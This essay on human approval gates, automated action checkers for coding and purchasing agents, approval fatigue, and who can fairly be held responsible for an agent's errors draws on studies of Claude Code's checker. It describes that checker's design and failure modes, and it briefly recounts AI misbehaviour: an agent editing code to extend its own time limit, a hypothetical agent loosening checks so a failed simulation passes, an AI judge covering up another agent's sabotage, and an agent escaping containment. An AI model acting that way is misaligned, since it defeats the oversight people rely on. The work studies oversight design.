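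One drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that requests to people nearly tripled. One of these requests was unnecessary, because the amount had changed but stayed within the approver's limit. A cruder version, which cancelled an approval after any change to the case, did worse. In five further cases full of irrelevant changes, it repeated its check 74 times and unnecessarily cancelled five approvals, while the selective version did neither. But the selective version works only if somebody has listed the right facts. If the firm forgets to include the supplier's status, the order goes out even if that status has changed since the approval.

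### Why reviewers stop reading

A gate can meet all of these conditions and still release an order that nobody considered. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention from answering too many requests. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about approvals. Only 47.7% thought they read requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, a fifth approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These figures are self-reported, so the real ones are probably worse.

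They do pay more attention when more is at stake. About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges.

Some people turn the approval gate off because it sends them too many requests. In the study of damaged files, 80 of the 290 reports involved a user who had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent started with permission checks bypassed. A firm that requires approval for everything may therefore have less control than one that requires it occasionally.

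Anthropic also found that users approved 97% of individual requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. A test of attention has to include a request that users should refuse.

### A test of people and an automated checker

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, and the researchers recorded only whether the tester approved it.

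The human testers refused the dangerous commands 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated checker in Claude Code, which blocked 89% of them. The testers caught about 17% early in the session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and benefits if customers leave agents running for longer, published the study to explain why it was making the automated checker the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they would lose nothing if a database was deleted. Developers might be more careful with their own code, or more careless because they wouldn't suspect that anyone was watching. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these limitations to reverse easily, but a firm's own buyers may not catch bad orders at the 13.6% rate.

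Reviewers did much better in other experiments. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who saw the most basic screen refused 45% of harmful requests. But they made only 12 decisions each and half of the requests were harmful, so they had much more reason to expect a harmful request than testers who had clicked through dozens of harmless commands.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

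### How the automated checker decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the checker. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also skip the check because the developer can review and reverse them. A second language model checks all other actions, including commands and connections to outside services.

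That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision.

Adding the second stage reduces the number of harmless actions blocked but lets more dangerous ones through. In a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. In a set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

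In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. If the office manager wrote "get whatever the new office needs", the purchasing agent's checker could make the same mistake and treat that as approval for €64,000 of monitors.

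The dangerous commands in the large study were meant to be obvious, so the 89% may overstate how well the checker handles cases that depend on consent. Anthropic warned that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the earlier checker was "arguably a regression". It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

When the checker blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start in automatic mode on every plan. So unless the engineering firm changes the setting, a model is the first to approve its coding agent's actions, and the firm needs to decide who answers for that model's mistakes.

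### What a second reviewer adds

Using both a person and a checker seems natural, and we can estimate from Anthropic's results what this would achieve. The checker blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that the checker allowed.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
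| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either could stop a command, together they would have stopped

(937 + 6) / 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

The checker alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a person gains about half a percentage point. Adding the checker to a person gains 76 points.

The person adds so little partly because the testers and the checker tended to catch the same commands. The checker missed 116. If the testers' catches had been independent of the checker's, they would have caught about 16 of those (13.6%), but they caught six. A second reviewer helps by catching the first one's mistakes, and a reviewer who notices only the most obvious dangers will catch few of them. The same applies when the second reviewer is a model. Telukunta and colleagues warn that agents built on the same underlying model can fail together, and they recommend using different models where mistakes would have serious consequences.

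The calculation also assumes that either reviewer can stop the command. Suppose instead that the checker only raises an objection and the person has the final say. If people behaved exactly as they did in the study, the firm would stop only the 137 commands that both of them caught:

137 / 1,053 ≈ 13.0%

That is probably too pessimistic, because a warning would make many people look again. An independent experiment suggests how much it might help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. In another, a model allowed the actions it judged acceptable and referred the rest to a person. The model referred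 all seven excessive actions, but people blocked only 53.9% of them.

The model had found every problem, but people let nearly half of them through. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since people may have liked some of the excessive actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight or buying $12 of travel insurance. Still, the result shows that a checker is much less effective if a person can approve what it flags.

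A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked the least, about 40%. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", which sent the decision back to them during the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. They may have done so because they felt protected by their rules, though Yan did not test this.

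A similar effect could weaken any arrangement with two reviewers. Automation bias may lead a buyer to pay less attention to an order when she knows a checker has already passed it. The 89.6% figure doesn't account for this, because Anthropic's testers and checker worked separately. It also doesn't account for the possibility that the buyer might catch many more than 13.6% if the checker handled the routine requests and she saw only a few difficult ones. The study shows that putting a tired person behind a good checker, with the same stream of requests, achieves almost nothing. It can't show that human review is useless, because nobody in it reviewed only a few difficult requests.

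### Fewer and larger gates

Defenders of human approval can reply that the testers faced the wrong kind of gate, and Anthropic's figures support them. Users rejected only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan describes a whole piece of work before it starts, and it concerns what users want, which they already know. An individual request is often a single line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* makes the related point that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while the most common prompts give them the least.

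The 39% figure calls for some caution, because people may reject a plan when they prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous. The figure shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a harmful step. An experiment like Anthropic's, with a dangerous step hidden in a plan, would better test whether they notice.

Experienced users seem to be moving away from approving individual actions. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users now supervised the agent by watching its work and stepping in when needed. It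 argues that laws should not require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

This reading is plausible, but the company has an obvious interest in it. The higher rate of interruptions doesn't show that users were catching dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more help. The study covers software, where a developer can run the code and see whether it works.

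Watching an agent also works only if there is time to intervene. A developer can stop a bad edit halfway and undo it, but an order can reach the supplier within a second unless the harness holds it first.

The firm can reduce the number of approval requests without weakening its gates, for example by using a sandbox, an isolated space where the agent can work freely without affecting anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. Sandboxing works only if somebody sets it up correctly, and it can't help with an order, which has to leave the sandbox to have any effect.

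The firm also has to compare the number of requests with the time its reviewers have. Telukunta and colleagues argue that human oversight fails when agents produce more varied behaviour than people can absorb, even with help from software. A rough version of this is easy to calculate. With Hossain and colleagues' best screen, people took about 33 seconds over each decision. A buyer who receives 200 requests a day would need

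200 × 33 seconds ≈ 1 hour 50 minutes

of continuous attention, and by the end she would be well past the point at which Anthropic's testers were missing 95% of the dangerous commands. With 20 requests she would need 11 minutes.

This suggests letting the purchasing agent search catalogues and draft orders freely. An automated checker would examine every order and could block any of them. The senior buyer would approve plans with a stated quantity and budget, and would see a final order only if it was expensive, hard to cancel or outside the plan. To release an order the checker had blocked, she would have to write down a reason instead of just clicking the usual button, and the head of procurement would review these overrides each month.

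Approval records don't show whether such a gate works, because a careful approval and a careless one leave the same entry. Telukunta and colleagues recommend measuring the quality of approvals as well as their number. The firm could do what Anthropic did and occasionally add a fake order that any attentive buyer would refuse, such as 400 monitors for an office with 40 desks. The harness would discard the order whatever the buyer decided. If buyers approve these orders, the firm should send them fewer requests or redesign the approval screen before it relies on the gate.

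## When a person can fairly be held to answer

Suppose the senior buyer approves the order for 400 monitors, the supplier delivers them, and the finance director asks her to explain. Whether that is fair depends on an argument that approval gates and stop buttons usually take for granted:

1. It is fair to make people answer only for what they could foresee and influence.
2. The control lets a person foresee and influence what the agent does.
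3. So it is fair to make that person answer for what the agent does.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the word "only" makes foresight and influence necessary but not sufficient. A trainee might see the order on a shared screen, realise it is wrong and be able to reach the stop button. The firm can wish she had spoken up, but it can't fairly hold her to answer, because purchasing isn't her job and nobody asked her to watch the agent. The argument also needs the condition that the person knowingly accepted a role, as the senior buyer and the head of procurement did.

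### Errors that nobody could predict

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) gives the classic reason to doubt that anyone has enough foresight and influence. He starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns down the house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Users learn what to expect from the instructions, or from common knowledge in the case of a candle, and so take over control from the manufacturer.

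Machines that learn while they work don't fit this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to its traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation, and the building's staff gave no command that caused it. Better programming wouldn't have removed the problem, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", where nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

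In his view, adding a supervisor doesn't close the gap if the machine is faster or better informed. He discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. An expert could check every diagnosis, but nobody would need the program if an expert were available. Similarly, a buyer who checked every supplier, price and quantity would save little time by using a purchasing agent.

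The purchasing agent doesn't learn the way the lifts do, although the notes its harness saves can have a similar effect. Its errors are still hard to predict. Nobody could have known that the sourcing agent would turn 40 into 400 that morning.

But anyone who had used the agents for a few months could have known that they sometimes get quantities wrong. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge. He writes that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee against errors or help to settle who is responsible. This seems right for a buyer who meets one unexpected error, but too strict for the manager, who needs an error rate to decide whether to use the agent at all.

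Enforced limits also give people a kind of foresight that Matthias doesn't consider. The head of procurement can't predict which supplier the agent will choose, but if the monthly spending limit works, she can predict the most it will spend without approval. She couldn't be sure of that maximum if the agent were only instructed to stay within it.

### The person nearest the accident

A control may give a person much less influence than it appears to. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents in which the public blamed an operator who had only limited control over an automated system. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

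One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that measured the water level directly. The operators had to infer that level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

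In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. During the stall, the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

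Elish explains that, under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 had not failed, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed. An approval gate can have the same effect. If the harness displays the order, waits for an answer and records it, the software has met its specification, and a bad order looks like the buyer's error even if she could not have noticed the problem.

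Elish doesn't claim that operators are blameless or that they always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Most of the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians' only sign of the fault was patients' reports of pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. This case gives the firm a reason not to decide who was at fault on the day the monitors arrive.

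Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents, so it shows how the wrong person can be blamed, but not how often this happens. A column on AIhub adds that people in this position do the unnoticed work that prevents most failures, while the AI gets the credit for being reliable. If the buyer corrects twenty quantities a month and nobody counts the corrections, the agent will appear reliable enough to be given more autonomy.

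### Oversight rules that excuse bad systems

Laws that require human oversight can make this worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests they can't, and so they make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. An agency that would struggle to defend a tool on its merits can say that an official checks every decision, and when the tool causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official.

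Green still held this view in 2025. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. A private firm has no public to approve its plan, but it can still provide the evidence. The engineering firm could run its test with fake orders before the agent goes live. If the buyers miss too many, the firm couldn't cite their approval as a safeguard.

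Green's survey covers governments, where software often advises an official on one case at a time. Agents add further difficulties. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They argue that a person can oversee an agent effectively only under four conditions:

- knowledge of what the agent can and can't do
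- sufficient sight of what it is doing
- real control over how it behaves
- the chance to intervene in time

Products tend to provide the last of these, through pause buttons and approval prompts, but neglect the others. Passi and Singh cite The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's research system. When its experiments ran past a time limit set by its users, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Someone who saw only the finished result would have had no reason to object. More reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people grow complacent when failures are rare.

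Whether a control gives someone foresight and influence is a question of fact, and the answer can differ between two buyers using the same screen. The firm therefore can't prove that a buyer had both just by showing that the control existed.

### Answering without control

The other premise, that people should answer only for what they could foresee and influence, conflicts with some well-established law. Under strict liability, a person must pay for certain kinds of harm even if nobody proves they were careless. The keeper of a dangerous animal is a traditional example. Under employer liability, a company pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal link to the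 harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

There are good reasons to make people pay for harm that wasn't their fault. It would be unfair for a stranger to bear the cost of an activity that a firm profits from. The firm can usually insure itself or raise its prices, and being liable gives it a reason to take precautions that no court would have thought of. These reasons apply to agents too, although an agent isn't an employee and courts may not treat it as one. If the purchasing agent causes a supplier a loss, the firm would have a poor defence in saying that nobody could have predicted it.

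This shows that the premise is false if "answer" means "pay", but not that the senior buyer deserves blame. Strict liability is easiest to justify when it falls on an organisation that can spread the cost, and she can't spread it.

The word "responsible" is similarly ambiguous. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines an HR executive, Herbert, whom a panel finds responsible for rejecting a candidate because of her ethnicity. The panel might mean that Herbert deserves blame, that he is the person who can explain the decision, or that the decision reflects his values. If Herbert had relied on an accredited hiring system without knowing it was biased, he might still be the right person to question, but it would be much harder to blame him.

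Philosophers disagree about whether someone can owe an explanation without being responsible for what happened. Lechterman distinguishes two kinds of accountability. The first concerns who committed a past wrong. The second arises whenever one person delegates power to another, who must then report on how they used it. An employee owes the employer an account of their work even when nobody has done anything wrong. Even if the head of procurement couldn't have foreseen an error, she can therefore owe the finance director an explanation of it.

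| Meaning of "answer" | Does it require foresight and influence? | Who can fairly do it for the monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the harm | No | The firm |
| Explain what happened | Not over the error itself, though the person needs access to the facts | The head of procurement |
| Take the blame | Yes | Whoever could have known and acted |

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a more demanding account of the control that blame requires. They developed it for autonomous weapons, using a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, but intended it to apply more widely. A person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but not in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that meaningful human control has two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

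Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. A program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies shows how tracking can fail. Its answers were good, but it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Good results are therefore not enough, because the system's behaviour also has to change when the relevant facts change.

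The €5,000 rule partly fails this test because it applies to the price of a single order rather than the size of the whole commitment. The two usually go together, but when the agent split the order for desks, no single order's price reflected the whole commitment.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet two conditions. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no one in their example meets both conditions.

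This could easily happen at the engineering firm. The IT department knows that the agents sometimes garble quantities when they hand over tasks, and assumes this is procurement's problem. The head of procurement accepts that she owns the ordering agent, but believes it is reliable. Although the ownership record is accurate, the tracing condition still fails. Kozlovski similarly argues that arbitrarily naming a self-driving car's safety driver as the responsible person doesn't satisfy the condition, because the driver also needs suitable training and a car designed so that they can act on that responsibility.

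Software can meet part of the tracking condition by enforcing the reasons that engineers can write as rules and by keeping the agent away from situations it handles badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. The purchasing firm could similarly limit the agent to a catalogue of ordinary office goods. A capable model may also respond to reasons that nobody wrote down, but the condition requires the system to do so "demonstrably and verifiably", which is much harder to show for a language model than for a spending limit.

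Kozlovski raises the further difficulty that the relevant reasons may not favour one option. Suppose one supplier is cheaper and another treats its workers better, and a sensible person could choose either. If the agent always takes the cheaper one, it makes no obvious mistake, but nobody at the firm decided that price should take priority. The head of procurement would then struggle to justify the choice as her own. The firm could have the agent refer close cases to her, if the agent can recognise them.

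Software contributes less to tracing. The harness can refuse to run an agent that has no owner, show the owner the agent's error rate and require her to complete a course. None of this ensures that she understands the agent or accepts that she must answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say designers have a duty to make it reasonably easy for users to find out, before relying on a system, whether it will let them do what they ought to do.

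### The reviewer, the button holder and the manager

Suppose a buyer approved the order for 400 monitors as her fiftieth request of the day. The screen showed the quantity, and she had the authority to refuse. It would be fair to blame her if this had been her third request and the screen had also shown that the office had 40 desks. By the fiftieth, she was probably missing most of the bad orders, as Anthropic's testers did. She can still explain what she saw and did, but much of the blame belongs to whoever decided how many requests she would receive.

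A buyer who stopped reading requests may still bear some responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that people who work with automated systems should check whether the system lets them meet their obligations. If the buyer knew she had stopped reading and could have reported it without being punished, she should have reported it. How much there is to review in each request also matters. Cheong and colleagues, who reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents, leave open whether approving a large set of agent-written code changes counts as meaningful control. They advise teams to keep such changes small enough to review.

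Now suppose that no approval was needed and the head of procurement had a working stop button, but no alarm reached her, so she had influence without foresight. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to use it. It would be as unfair to blame her for not pressing it as it would have been to blame the Therac-25 technicians.

Her earlier choices could change this. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. If the head of procurement had turned off the alerts in March because they annoyed her, she would be responsible for the monitors because of that decision. If the IT department never connected the alarm, responsibility would depend on who there should have tested it.

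The third person is a manager who switched on an automated approver and never saw the order. She may have had the most relevant foresight and influence, even though she seems the least involved, because she could find out how often the approver lets bad orders through and she decided which orders it could approve. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. If the manager looked at the evidence, limited the approver to cheap orders and had staff audit a sample, she can justify her decision even though one order went wrong. She deserves blame if she switched it on without finding out how often it failed, but if the supplier hid the failure rate from her, the supplier deserves the blame.

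*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agent over several days in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. No person directed each step, but OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, had made it less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. The people who made those choices are the ones to question, even if none of them knew what the agent was doing at the time.

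### Reliability before blame

An engineer might think it doesn't matter whether a person can fairly be held to answer. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that firms should often govern agents like critical infrastructure and concentrate on preventing bad actions.

The argument begins with deterrence. A scientist deciding whether to hide a fault in an experiment knows she would be risking her career. An agent's developers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but that prospect gives it no personal stake when it chooses an action. Punishing the firm affects the agent only through the precautions the firm then takes. DeBardeleben imagines an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the program finish by loosening the permitted error or dropping the measurement that reveals the fault, and knowing whom to blame wouldn't stop it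 from doing either.

DeBardeleben would therefore give agents as few permissions as possible, test their changes in isolation, keep actions reversible and refuse any action whose authorisation is unclear. The component that proposes an action should never be its only reviewer. With these precautions, a modest model could be safer than a stronger one that has direct access and poor logs.

Blame can also get in the way of finding causes. Elish cites Jerome Lederer, a leading air accident investigator, who objected in 1974 that "pilot error" doesn't explain why an accident happened. He wanted categories such as errors caused by the aircraft's design. A firm that closes its inquiry once it learns which buyer clicked "approve" will probably leave the same approval queue in place for the next buyer. Matthias notes that where nobody was at fault, society can spread the cost through insurance or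 taxation.

One objection is that the law already holds deployers liable, as it does the users of other machines. DeBardeleben accepts that liability is necessary, but distinguishes "who pays after failure" from what prevents a doubtful action from going ahead. The distinction is persuasive and fits the case of the three people at the firm, where the most useful decisions came long before the order. But this is an argument about design, with no test of whether firms that adopt the design have fewer accidents. Independent review can also fail. In an Anthropic simulation, an AI judge declined to report a research agent's sabotage because it shared the agent's objection to the work.

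Under the infrastructure view, someone also has to justify the error rate the firm accepts. If the firm accepts one wrongly rejected bid in every thousand, it has decided how much harm to suppliers is tolerable without giving them a say. The head of procurement would answer for that figure and for the limits on the agent, which is fairer than making her answer for each order.

### What the person harmed still needs

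Suppose a sole trader who fits out offices bids for a €20,000 contract. The client firm's AI sourcing agent rejects her bid because it misreads her delivery time of four weeks as four months. If the firm focuses on blame, it may discipline the buyer who approved the rejection, and if it focuses on reliability, it will correct how the agent reads delivery times. In either case, the trader has lost the contract and may never learn why.

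*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides Matthias's gap into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm). Disciplining the buyer deals at most with culpability, and correcting the software is part of active responsibility, but neither gives the trader an account of what happened.

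She first needs an explanation that tells her software ranked the bids and recorded her delivery time as four months. A letter saying that her bid "did not meet our requirements" might lead her to blame her own paperwork, and Elish warns that people may not use their legal rights if they think they are at fault. The firm's log contains both facts, but she has no access to it, and a list of tool calls would mean little to her.

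She then needs a way to contest the decision. DeBardeleben's proposed reviews take place within the deployer's system, and none begins with a complaint from outside. The firm might give her a contact address, but this helps little unless the person who reads the messages can reopen the ranking. The same agent would probably repeat the error if asked to look again. As a sole trader, she may be able to challenge the decision under the GDPR, but a limited company usually couldn't.

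Finally, she needs redress, which she can claim only if someone has told her about the error. Before the firm signs with another supplier, it can put her bid back in the ranking. Afterwards it may only be able to pay her, and strict liability or insurance could make that easier because she wouldn't have to prove who was careless.

Lechterman argues that people whom AI treats badly are entitled to demand an account and seek redress, and calls the lack of any way to do so "a glaring source of injustice". He also thinks that an AI system has to be accountable to its designers and operators before it can realistically be accountable to anyone else. In the trader's case, for example, the firm can't explain the ranking to her if it can't find out how the agent reached it.

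Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents provide access to incident records, an independent review and a clear procedure for reporting failures. For the engineering firm, this could mean a rejection letter that lists the facts the agent used and names a buyer who had no part in the decision and can reverse it. The firm would wait ten days before signing the contract. The trader would see "four months" in the letter, write to the buyer and get her bid back into the competition before the contract was signed.
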